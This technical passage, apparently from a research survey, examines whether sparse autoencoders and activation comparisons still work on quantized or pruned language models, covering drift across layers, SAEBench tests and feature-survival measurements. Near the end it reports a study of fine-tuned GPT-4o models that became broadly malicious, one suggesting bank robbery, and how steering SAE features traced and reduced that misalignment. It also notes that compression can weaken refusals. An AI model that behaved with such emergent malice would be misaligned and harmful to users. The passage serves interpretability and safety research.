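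The 4-bit error seems to have some structure that a diff might find, although the paper describes the error as resembling random noise. The overlap of 0.3 is far above the roughly 0.01 (50/4,096) expected for two random sets of 50 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

A diff-SAE can test whether the activation differences recur in the same directions, because a sparse dictionary works well only if they do. If the differences in Gemma 2 2B were pure Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, an SAE with 2,304 perpendicular features, 100 of them active at a time, would explain only about 20% of the variance. The small diff-SAE of Dumas and colleagues, with the same number of total and active features, explained 76%. For a quantized model, one could train a second diff-SAE on random noise of the same size and check whether the real one explains a clearly larger share of the variance.

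**A mean difference** is harder to interpret after rounding than after fine-tuning. For a single matrix that receives the same input *x* in both models, the output error is $\Delta W x$, so its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W x] = \Delta W\,\bar x$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. The input-dependent errors mostly average out. If each has length 5 and a random direction, their mean over 10,000 independent tokens has a length of about 5/√10,000, or 0.05.

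The remaining shift is real and may affect behaviour. But it comes from rounding, so Patchscope has no training topic to reveal, and the words it returns may be arbitrary. Measuring how far the mean activation moves along a direction chosen in advance, such as the refusal direction, is probably more useful. Even this measurement can fail to explain the behaviour, as it did in Kaya's copies of Qwen2.5-3B.

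**Very large coordinates** can also distort the comparison. Suppose the base activation is (100, 1, 1, 1). An error of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a squared length of 1.75, or 0.02% of the activation's 10,003. An error of (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a squared length of 25.03, or 0.25%. The second error looks more than ten times worse, although it changes the last three coordinates by only 10%, while the first changes them by 50%.

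*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of different-sized models from the same family, quantized in the same way, to test whether the model with less relative error also kept more of its accuracy. It did in only 47.7% of pairs when the squared error was summed over all layers and coordinates, which is no better than chance, but in almost 90% when the error of a typical coordinate was used. A report on activation differences should therefore give the median coordinate's relative error as well as the total.

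### How the error builds up with depth

Let $R_\ell$ be the squared error entering layer ℓ of a quantized model, divided by the squared size of the original activation. Zhou and colleagues approximate its growth by

$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell$$

where $Q_\ell$ is the new error and $G_\ell$ the factor by which the layer amplifies or shrinks the old one. They separate the two with a pair of control runs. Passing the original activation through the quantized layer gives the new error, and passing the quantized model's activation through the original layer shows what happens to the old error.

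Small differences in *G* have a large effect on the final error. If each of 32 layers adds an error of 0.5%, the final error is 16% when *G* is 1 and about 100% when *G* is 1.1.

Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to 3 bits. In the early, middle and late thirds of the models, more of a layer's error came from previous layers than from the layer itself. The smaller models steadily amplified this inherited error in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a bound in which every later layer can amplify an early error, but not every layer in the Qwen3 models did so.

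Two other studies also measured drift by layer:

- *RDQ* (2026) reports that drift grew exponentially over 32 layers with plain rounding at 3 bits. Across several quantization methods and bit widths, total drift had a correlation of 0.999 with the logarithm of perplexity. The variance of the residual stream itself also rose from about 0.0001 to 0.65, so raw differences would have grown even at a constant relative error.
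- *LoopQuant* (2026) studies two Ouro models, which pass activations through the same layers several times, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. With conventional quantization methods, the relative error on mathematics problems accumulated and spiked at regular intervals.

*RDQ* reports a near-perfect correlation between drift and average prediction quality. This does not imply that drift predicts changes in refusal, since errors of similar size can increase or decrease refusal.

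Drift also depends on the text. Zhou and colleagues found that the same 3-bit weights produced more relative error on mathematics problems than on encyclopedia text or commonsense questions, mainly because the activations on mathematics problems aligned more closely with the weight errors. A drift curve measured on encyclopedia text may therefore poorly predict drift on harmful requests.

### Why the first large difference can mislead

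In a quantized model, the activations usually differ from the first layer onward, so which layer counts as the first with a large difference depends on an arbitrary threshold. That layer also may not be where the changed behaviour starts, because the size of a difference is a poor measure of its importance. An error of length 3 at layer 5 has no effect if no later layer uses that direction, while an error of length 0.3 at layer 20 may be enough to replace "I" with "Sure".

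*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* applies the logit lens to facts that a 4-bit model got wrong. The right answer still gained probability in the middle and later layers, though less strongly than at 16 bits, before other tokens overtook it. The activations had already drifted in the earlier layers, but the wrong answer took the lead only near the end, so neither point alone is where the error arose.

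A better approach is to compare prompts on which the behaviour changed with similar prompts on which it did not. The base model should be about equally confident on both groups, because near-ties change easily. Subtracting one group's mean activation difference between the two models from the other group's, at each layer and at the token just before the replies diverge, removes any shift common to both groups. If a clear difference first appears at layer 20, something related to the change is visible there, but an earlier layer may have produced it in a form that the group means did not reveal.

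## Checking whether the base model's sparse autoencoder still works after compression

Running the base model's SAE on the derivative takes the least compute of any way to look for changed features. Training a new SAE takes much more. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used 500 million tokens of text per SAE, and Gemma-2-2B needs a separate SAE for each of its 26 layers. A new SAE also comes without labels. If researchers have worked out that a certain feature responds to dangerous requests, that label applies only to the SAE they studied, because a retrained SAE will have a different dictionary of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features.

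A frozen SAE can fail on the compressed model in three ways. It may reconstruct activations poorly, its features may fire on the wrong inputs, or changing those features may no longer have the expected effect.

### Tests for the three failures

SAEBench is a suite of tests for all three. Karvonen and colleagues built it to compare different SAEs on one model, but it can also compare the same SAE on two models. The full suite takes under two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup.

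For reconstruction, SAEBench reports the explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, and a KL score. The KL score compares the model's normal output *p* with its output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and with its output when zeros replace them:

$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{SAE}})}{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{zero}})}$$

A high score can hide a fairly large change in the model's output. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested a pruned Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 12 gave a KL divergence of 10.125, and using the SAE's reconstruction instead gave 0.114. The score is 0.989, mainly because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly. But 0.114 is more than twice the divergence measured in the first section when "I" changed to "Sure",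 so the raw divergence is worth reporting too.

SAEBench tests whether features fire when they should by measuring feature absorption. Suppose a feature for words starting with S fires on seven of ten such words. It misses "short" and "small", where a feature for small size fires instead, and "sound", where no relevant feature fires. The small-size feature has absorbed two of the ten cases. The miss on "sound" doesn't count as absorption, so the score can improve when features stop working altogether. That may be why magnitude pruning lowered one absorption score (lower is supposed to be better) from 0.137 to 0.118 in the late layers of Gemma-2-2B. A more direct check is to correlate each feature's activity in the two models on the same tokens, as Duan did.

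Three tests cover interventions:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. If its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, the probe learns to use gender to predict profession. The test then sets a few gender features to zero and measures how much the probe improves on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and a probe trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33.
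- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** zeroes the features for one class and compares the damage to different probes. If the probe for book reviews loses 30 points and two others lose 5 and 1, the score is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27.
- **RAVEL** changes the model's own output. It copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

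SCR and TPP use only stored activations and probes, so they can't show that a feature has lost its influence on what the model writes. They also normally choose which features to zero separately for each model, so a good score on the derivative doesn't show that a feature labelled in the base model still has the same function.

Chanin found more serious problems with both SCR and TPP. On synthetic activations with known features, an SAE built from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With the usual ten features zeroed, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Chanin recommends against using either test. The most reliable test in the audit was sae-probes, which trains classifiers on the activity of a few features across 113 datasets. RAVEL's combined score also varied very little between runs.

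### Reconstruction on pruned models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* includes a test of Google's published SAEs on pruned versions of two Gemma models. The table combines the results with each model's perplexity:

| Model | Pruning | FVU | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
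| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people can keep using existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to moderate sparsity. The Gemma 3 results are weak support for this, because at 50% sparsity the model no longer works and there is little point in interpreting it. The SAE still reconstructs 97.6% of the variance, but the model's perplexity is 34,020, which means its next-token predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 34,020 options.

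The very low FVU for Gemma 3 may come from a few very large coordinates that account for most of the variance. When the team rescaled every coordinate to the same variance and trained its own SAEs, the FVU on the unpruned model was 0.367. Those SAEs also differed in other ways, so the rescaling may not explain the higher FVU, but the result is still a reason to check the FVU of typical coordinates as well as the total.

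### Original or retrained?

In their 2025 study, Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to prune half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the original SAE with one retrained on the pruned model, and with copies of the original SAE that had some of their own weights pruned. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the first two scored as follows:

| Measurement | Attention output, original | Attention output, retrained | Residual stream, original | Residual stream, retrained |
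|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Raw KL divergence | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.219 |
| Explained variance | 0.802 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Active features per token | 89 | 2,835 | 82 | 4,659 |

The original SAE disturbs the output less, while the retrained one explains more variance. The comparison is unfair, though, because the retrained SAE uses thousands of features per token (last row), and that alone should enable it to explain more variance. Zeroing ten of its features also removes very little, which could explain its SCR score of 0.047 on the residual stream, compared with 0.243 for the original. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range of matched sparsities because many scores depend on sparsity.

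The scores for MLP outputs are not comparable, although they favour the original SAE even more (0.777 to 0.502). The model's loss without any SAE is 5.056 in one run and 3.125 in the other, so the runs must have used different models or different text.

The study is decent evidence that the original SAE remains usable on this pruned model, but it doesn't show that the original is better than a well-trained replacement. Pruning the SAE seems to have no clear benefit beyond saving memory. Removing a quarter of its weights left the KL score at 0.989 on the residual stream but lowered it to 0.821 on attention outputs. In GPT-2 Small, removing up to 90% of the SAE's weights only slightly increased its reconstruction error on MLP outputs and the residual stream.

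### When reconstruction looks fine but interventions fail

Gupte and colleagues (2026) ran SAEBench with fixed SAEs on Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, pruned with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, 50% magnitude pruning lowered the KL score only from 0.989 to 0.964 but lowered SCR from 0.305 to 0.130. Wanda left the KL score at 0.989 and lowered SCR to 0.240.

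They take this as evidence that reconstruction scores understate the damage. The apparent understatement is partly due to how the KL score is scaled. Its shortfall from a perfect 1 rose from 0.011 to 0.036, so the SAE's disturbance of the output, relative to zeroing, roughly tripled. The fall in SCR is unlikely to be noise, since it averages 0.175 over nine layers, and Chanin estimates that two single runs of this test on a Gemma-2-2B SAE must differ by 0.031 to be reliably different. The meaning of the fall is less clear, given the other problems with SCR.

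The damage also varied a lot between models. Magnitude pruning lowered the average KL score from 0.926 to 0.642 in Pythia-70M but only from 0.972 to 0.967 in Mistral-7B, where the team could test just three layers.

### A bound on the reconstruction error

Gupte and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a frozen SAE can get. Let *h* be the base activation, *S(h)* its reconstruction and *h* + δ the derivative's activation. They assume that the SAE is Lipschitz, which means that there is a constant *L* such that moving the input by some distance moves the reconstruction by at most *L* times that distance. The derivation has three steps:

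1. Split the new error into the old error, the shift in the activation and the shift in the reconstruction:

$$h+\delta-S(h+\delta) = [h-S(h)] + \delta + [S(h)-S(h+\delta)]$$

2. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and the last part is at most $L\|\delta\|$ long:

$$\|h+\delta-S(h+\delta)\| \le \|h-S(h)\| + (1+L)\|\delta\|$$

3. Square both sides and average over tokens. Let $E_0$ be the old mean squared error, $E_1$ the new one and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $\|\delta\|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $\|h-S(h)\|\,\|\delta\|$ is at most $\sqrt{E_0}\,\varepsilon$, so

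$$E_1 \le E_0 + 2(1+L)\sqrt{E_0}\,\varepsilon + (1+L)^2\varepsilon^2 = \big(\sqrt{E_0} + (1+L)\varepsilon\big)^2$$

If the activation is the output of a single compressed matrix, $\varepsilon^2$ is that matrix's perturbation energy.

In the toy SAE, quantization moved the activation from (2.2, 1.5) to (2.3, 0.9), a distance of 0.61. The reconstruction error before quantization had length 0.1, and *L* is about 1.4 between these two points. The upper bound on the squared error is therefore (0.1 + 2.4 × 0.61)², or about 2.4, but the actual squared error was 0.29.

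Because the bound is an upper limit, a small ε guarantees limited damage, but a larger ε doesn't necessarily cause more. For example, SparseGPT had lower perturbation energy than Wanda in the early, middle and late layers of Gemma-2-2B, yet the SAE explained more variance after Wanda in all three groups. Both methods did much better than magnitude pruning, which had by far the highest energy, so the theory correctly predicts the largest difference.

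**The Lipschitz assumption fails for the main model in the study.** The Gemma SAEs come from Google's Gemma Scope collection, which uses the JumpReLU activation function instead of ReLU. JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold θ and passes larger values through unchanged. With θ = 2, an input of 1.99 gives 0 and an input of 2.01 gives 2.01. Two inputs on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, but their outputs still differ by at least 2, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant *L*.

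The bound can be repaired by separating out the jump:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-\theta) + \theta\cdot\mathbf{1}[x>\theta]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[x>\theta]$ is 1 when *x* exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The first term is Lipschitz. The second changes by θ whenever a feature switches on or off. If the decoder vectors have length one, the bound for a single token becomes

$$\|h+\delta-S(h+\delta)\| \le \|h-S(h)\| + (1+L)\|\delta\| + \sum_{i\ \text{switched}}\theta_i$$

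where *L* now applies to the SAE without the jumps. Anyone with both models can compute the extra term by recording which features switched. A small rounding error could matter a great deal if many features are close to their thresholds.

### Are the middle layers really the most fragile?

Gupte and colleagues found that the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B degrade most, despite having the lowest perturbation energy. This does not contradict the bound, because δ also includes errors inherited from earlier layers. A proper test would average the squared difference between the two models' residual streams at the SAE's input.

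The claim about the middle layers is itself less solid than it sounds. These are the changes from the unpruned model at 50% sparsity, calculated from the group averages:

| Test | Magnitude, early | Magnitude, middle | Magnitude, late | Wanda, early | Wanda, middle | Wanda, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | −1% | −2% | −2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Explained variance | −6% | −11% | −13% | −2% | −3% | −1% |
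| Mean squared error | +53% | +60% | +106% | +9% | +8% | +3% |
| SCR | −34% | −57% | −18% | −13% | −21% | −4% |
| TPP | −31% | −79% | −83% | −30% | −28% | −24% |

With magnitude pruning, the late layers do as badly as the middle layers or worse on every test here except SCR. With Wanda, the middle layers do worst on SCR and, by a small margin, on explained variance. The reported peak in the middle layers therefore depends heavily on SCR, a test that Chanin advises against.

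Gupte and colleagues write that magnitude pruning does the most damage on every test at every layer, but their per-layer results include exceptions. At layer 23, for example, SCR rose from 0.386 to 0.431 under magnitude pruning and stayed at 0.386 under Wanda. Testing the layer of interest is safer than predicting the damage from its depth.

### Evidence for quantized models

We have very little evidence on how well frozen SAEs work with the quantizers people use, such as GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit floating point. The closest test is Duan's, which used simple round-to-nearest quantization and ran the rounded weights in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. In Gemma-2-2B, 99.1% of active features still closely followed their original activity at 8 bits, but only 12.4% did at 4 bits. Duan did not test interventions, and warns that the rates may differ for deployed quantizers.

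GPTQ might do less damage than plain rounding at the same number of bits because, like SparseGPT, it adjusts the remaining weights to offset errors. But the comparison of Wanda with SparseGPT suggests that a smaller output error doesn't always mean the SAE works better. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, 8-bit floating point changed more answers than 8-bit integers did, so it may do more damage, although the two formats ran in different engines.

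The pruning studies don't cover instruction-tuned models either, and a change in refusal matters most in those models. A researcher with a 4-bit GPTQ copy of a chat model therefore has to run the checks.

### Deciding whether to reuse, adjust or retrain

The following procedure uses the behaviour under study as the main test:

1. Undo any rotation and run both models on the same text, including prompts on which the behaviour changed. Repeat the measurements on several samples of text to learn how much they vary.
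2. Insert the SAE's reconstructions into both models and measure the behaviour again. Suppose compression lowered refusal from 60% to 40%. If the rates with reconstructions are 57% and 38%, the SAE has kept the difference. If they are 35% and 34%, it has lost what the researcher wants to explain, however good its FVU.
3. Compare FVU, the number of active features per token and the activity of the relevant features on matching tokens.
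4. Choose features in the base model, ablate the same ones in both models and compare the effects on the output.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The behavioural difference survives reconstruction, and the relevant features fire and respond to ablation as before | Reuse the SAE unchanged |
| The relevant features still follow their old activity, but reconstruction is worse because the mean activation has shifted | Adjust: subtract the shift before encoding and add it back after decoding |
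| The relevant features still rank tokens in the same order, but fire much more or less often | Adjust: reset their thresholds |
| The relevant features no longer follow their old activity, or ablating them no longer has a similar effect | Retrain |
| The behavioural difference disappears when the reconstructions are inserted | Retrain, or train a crosscoder on both models |

None of the three pruning studies tested these two adjustments, so steps 2 to 4 should be repeated after making them. Both adjustments can also hide part of the change. If a feature for dangerous requests fires half as often because the quantized model represents danger more weakly, lowering the feature's threshold would restore the firing rate and hide that weakening. The original measurements should therefore be kept.

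An ablation can fail even when the SAE still works, because the feature may have kept its meaning while later layers stopped using it. The failure is then a clue to the changed behaviour. Checking whether the feature still fires on the right inputs helps to distinguish this case from a broken SAE.

A retrained SAE should match the original in dictionary size, training text and active features per token, to avoid the problem in the 2025 comparison. Sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score are better than SCR and TPP for measuring its general quality. In Chanin's tests, a difference of 0.008 on sae-probes with five features, or 0.004 on RAVEL, was enough to exceed the noise between single runs.

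## Measuring which features survive quantization or pruning

Whether to reuse an SAE or retrain it depends partly on whether the relevant features still activate in a similar pattern after compression. Duan measured this for each feature by running the original and compressed models on the same tokens, passing their activations at one layer through the same frozen SAE, and correlating the feature's strengths in the two models.

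Let $a_t$ be the feature's strength at token *t* in the base model minus its mean strength there, and $b_t$ the same quantity in the derivative. The score is then

$$c = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \sum_t b_t^2}}$$

Suppose a feature for dangerous requests has strengths 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 on five tokens in the base model, and 0, 1, 0, 2 and 2 on the same tokens in a quantized copy. The means are 2 and 1, so the deviations from the mean are −2, −2, −1, 1 and 4 in the base model and −1, 0, −1, 1 and 1 in the copy. Multiplying the two deviations for each token and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8. The squared deviations sum to 26 in the base model and 4 in the copy, so the correlation is 8/√(26 × 4), or about 0.78. Half of the 8 comes from the last token, where the feature is strongest in the base model.

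Correlation does not measure changes in overall strength. A second copy with strengths 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the feature is only half as strong as before. That could easily be enough to change refusal, so the report should also include the feature's mean strength, which fell from 2 to 1 in both copies.

### Survival from 8 bits to 4

Duan applied this procedure to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using published SAEs for layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. The text was 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. A feature counts as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9, damaged if it is below 0.5, and blurred if it is in between.

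| Bits | Pythia: survived | Blurred | Damaged | Perplexity change | Gemma: survived | Blurred | Damaged | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 49.5% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
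| 4 | 14.5% | 47.8% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

The percentages cover only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the base model. That leaves 5,688 of the 32,768 features in Pythia's SAE and 7,144 of the 16,384 in Gemma's. A feature for harmful requests may fire too rarely on Wikipedia text to be included.

A simple noise model accounts for most of the gradual decline. If rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to a feature whose own standard deviation is *s*, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/s^2}$, which is also the formula for the cosine between two sets of weights. The feature survives as long as σ is less than about 0.48*s*. Duan's weight errors roughly double with each bit removed. If σ does too, then starting from Gemma's median correlation of 0.903 at 6 bits, the formula predicts 0.72 at 5 bits and 0.46 at 4. Duan measured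 0.78 and 0.45. The fit is worse at 8 bits, where the formula predicts 0.993 and the measured median is 0.971, so rounding noise may not be the only thing lowering Gemma's scores.

### Which features are fragile

The same formula suggests that weak features should degrade first. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between a feature's original and noisy values drops to 0.71 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only to 0.99 if it is 4.

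Duan also found that stronger features were more likely to survive quantization. Duan sorted Gemma's features into quarters by their peak strength in the full-precision model. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the strongest. In Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

Duan also trained a classifier to predict which features survive at 6 bits from four full-precision statistics: rarity, mean strength, peak strength, and the ratio of peak to mean. Its AUC was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, so random guessing would give 0.5.

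Rarity got the largest weight, with rarer features surviving more often. This is less surprising than it looks. If *f* is the share of tokens on which a feature fires and μ is its mean strength over all tokens, including those where it is silent, then

$$-\ln f + \ln \mu = \ln(\mu/f)$$

A feature's average strength when it fires is μ/*f*, where μ is its mean strength over all inputs and *f* is how often it fires. Of two features with the same μ, the rarer one must therefore fire more strongly, so the classifier, which sees both rarity and log mean strength, may be using rarity mainly to work out strength. Its separate weights are also hard to interpret because the log of the peak-to-mean ratio is log peak minus log mean, which makes one of the four statistics redundant. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also found that rare features survive better, using a separate SAE for each pruned model.

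Duan trained and tested each classifier on features of the same model at the same bit width, so the AUC doesn't show how well a classifier would work on a new model. Anyone who has the compressed model can measure survival directly, so the prediction is more useful for choosing which features to investigate. A weak feature that blurs is unremarkable, but a strong one that was expected to survive deserves a closer look if it doesn't.

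### Rounding and pruning blur the same features

To compare two kinds of compression, Duan pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copy. This took 17.5% sparsity for Pythia and about 16% for Gemma. The Jaccard overlap between the features lost in each copy (the number lost in both divided by the number lost in at least one) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma.

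Those numbers should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. On Gemma, 48.7% of features failed after rounding and 61.4% after pruning. Two random sets of those sizes would share 0.487 × 0.614, or 29.9%, of all features, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.37. The chance level for Pythia is 0.24. Duan found an overlap of 0.79 on Gemma, which is the largest possible for sets of those sizes (48.7/61.4), so nearly every feature that failed after rounding also failed after pruning.

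Duan concludes that both methods put features with weak signals at risk, which seems right. Almost any disturbance would degrade these features, so most of them are poor candidates for explaining why a behaviour changed in one copy but not in another.

### Was Gemma working normally?

Duan's main claim is that perplexity can miss feature damage. The best example is Gemma quantized to 7 bits, where perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features blurred. Perplexity improved in all five random samples of text that Duan tried, so sampling noise does not explain the result.

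The full-precision model's perplexity is far too high. Duan measured 458.5 in the same separate 256-token blocks used for the features. Short blocks raise perplexity because each one starts without context, but a sliding window of 2,048 tokens still gave 46.4. For comparison, radi-cho's *gemma 2 2b AWQ* reports 11.05 on the same Wikipedia dataset for a 4-bit copy of this model, and the original should normally do at least as well. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) gives 8.5 to 13.2 for compressed copies of "Gemma 2B", but this is only a rough guide because that model is probably the previous generation. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports 410 for the unpruned Gemma 2 2B, calls it anomalous and suggests a mismatch in context length. Duan's sliding-window result shows that context length explains only part of the excess.

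A missing start token, a special token that some models expect at the beginning of every input, could explain the rest. Many attention heads give this token most of their attention when they aren't needed, which limits how much information they mix between the other tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models with this token always in first place. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, or the perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the Open LLM Leaderboard's staff said the same omission most likely caused suspiciously low results for Gemma 2 9B.

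Duan does not report how the start token was handled. The method cuts one long stream of tokens into blocks, so unless the code added the start token to each block, at most the first block would have had it. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by adding the token to every block, confirming that perplexity falls to around 11, and measuring feature survival again.

Omitting the start token could affect the features as well as perplexity. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' activations if the start token was missing. If rounding errors also spread further without it, Duan's survival rates underestimate how many features survive when Gemma is running normally. The improvement at 7 bits could also have occurred only because the model was in an abnormal state, where a little noise happened to reduce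 its errors.

The claim is weaker without the Gemma results. In Pythia, perplexity rose with every bit removed, and the features degraded along with it. But at 7 bits, perplexity rose only 2.3% while 13.7% of features fell below 0.9, so a developer looking at perplexity alone could still underestimate the internal change.

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* applied standard quantizers to Gemma 3 4B and 12B and found that the models' published SAEs reconstructed the 4-bit activations about as well as the originals, which seems at first to contradict Duan. FVU rose from 0.0035 to 0.0038 in the 4B model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 in the 12B model. Quantization had moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's usual error, so the test could have detected a reconstruction failure.

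Both results can be true, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation well with the wrong features. In the toy SAE, the dictionary can describe almost the same activation, (2.2, 1.5), either with the question and French-text features or mostly with the danger feature. The Gemma 3 study proposes comparing individual features next. Running Duan's correlations on those copies would show whether blurring is also common with quantizers people use.

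### How the threshold and the layer change the result

The 0.9 cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it changes the result a lot. On Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features survive at a cutoff of 0.8, 62.4% at 0.9 and 44.4% at 0.95. The share of damaged features rises from 0.04% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 9.5% at 0.7. On Gemma at 7 bits, the median correlation is 0.950, so a cutoff of 0.95 would lower survival from 81% to about 50%. A study should publish the whole distribution of correlations, or at least results at several cutoffs.

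The choice of layer matters even more. At 6 bits, 99.95% of features survive at Pythia's layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. At 5 bits, the figures are 94.7% and 38.0%. Duan takes the results from both layers as a sign that the pattern is not specific to one layer, but the survival rates differ greatly between them. Errors from the extra layers probably contribute to this gap, and differences between the two SAEs may too. A survival rate measured at one layer with one SAE is therefore a poor summary of a whole model.

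By comparison, the choice of text sample mattered little. On three random sets of about 100,000 tokens, feature survival at 6 bits ranged from 63.0% to 64.4%.

### A better null comparison

As a null test, Duan compared Pythia with itself on the same tokens, and every feature scored 1. This shows that the code pairs up the tokens correctly and adds no noise, but identical weights and code could hardly have given any other result. The test doesn't measure how many features would degrade in an altered copy whose behaviour had not changed.

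Kaya's shuffled rounding errors provide a better null. Copies of Qwen2.5-3B with these shuffled errors had errors as large as the real 4-bit copy's, yet the harmful-reply rate hardly moved. A researcher could make, say, 20 such copies, confirm that each behaves like the base model, and compute every feature's correlation in all of them. Suppose a feature's correlation is 0.80 in the real copy. If it is between 0.78 and 0.84 in the shuffled copies, any error of this size blurs the feature. A range of 0.93 to 0.95 would instead mean that the blurring is specific to the real rounding error and the feature is worth investigating.

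Some features will look specific to the real copy by chance. With 20 shuffled copies and one real one, each feature has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lowest in the real copy even if nothing sets that copy apart. About 340 of Gemma's 7,144 active features would do so. The researcher should look for features whose scores in the real copy fall well below the shuffled range, then repeat the measurement on new text.

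### What a lower correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.7 has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different check.

The derivative may represent the same concept along a slightly different direction, which the frozen encoder measures less accurately. To test this, one can fit a linear probe that predicts how strongly the feature fired in the base model from the derivative's activations. If the probe does well on new text, the derivative still contains the information.

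**A small shift in the SAE's inputs may look like a large change in a feature.** Gemma's SAE uses JumpReLU, which outputs zero for inputs up to a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. With a threshold of 2, inputs of 2.2, 2.1, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give feature strengths of 2.2, 2.1, 0, 0 and 0. If compression lowers every input by 0.15, only the first stays above the threshold, at 2.05. The correlation between the original and compressed models' strengths is then 0.64, although the correlation between their inputs is 1. Computing both correlations makes this error detectable.

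**The model may be computing something else.** It may no longer recognize some dangerous requests, or may confuse them with harmless ones. The natural check is to read the tokens on which the two models disagree most, ideally with labels showing which requests are dangerous. Of the three explanations, only this one would by itself imply a loss of information.

Even small losses might matter when a task needs many features at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. To reconcile this with Duan's results, it suggests that single blurred features remain usable while precise combinations of them fail. If a definition needed ten features and each were independently right 90% of the time, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the paper did not examine the models'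 activations.

### Ranking features by how much they change

Survival rates describe the whole dictionary, but explaining a behaviour requires finding the few features that matter to it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows how a frozen SAE can help find them in fine-tuned models. The study used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on insecure code or on bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance. These models became malicious much more broadly, and one suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

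The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained before this fine-tuning, and worked as follows:

1. Measure each feature's mean activation on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much their means rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these features. Keep the ones that produce the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
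4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction and check that misalignment falls.

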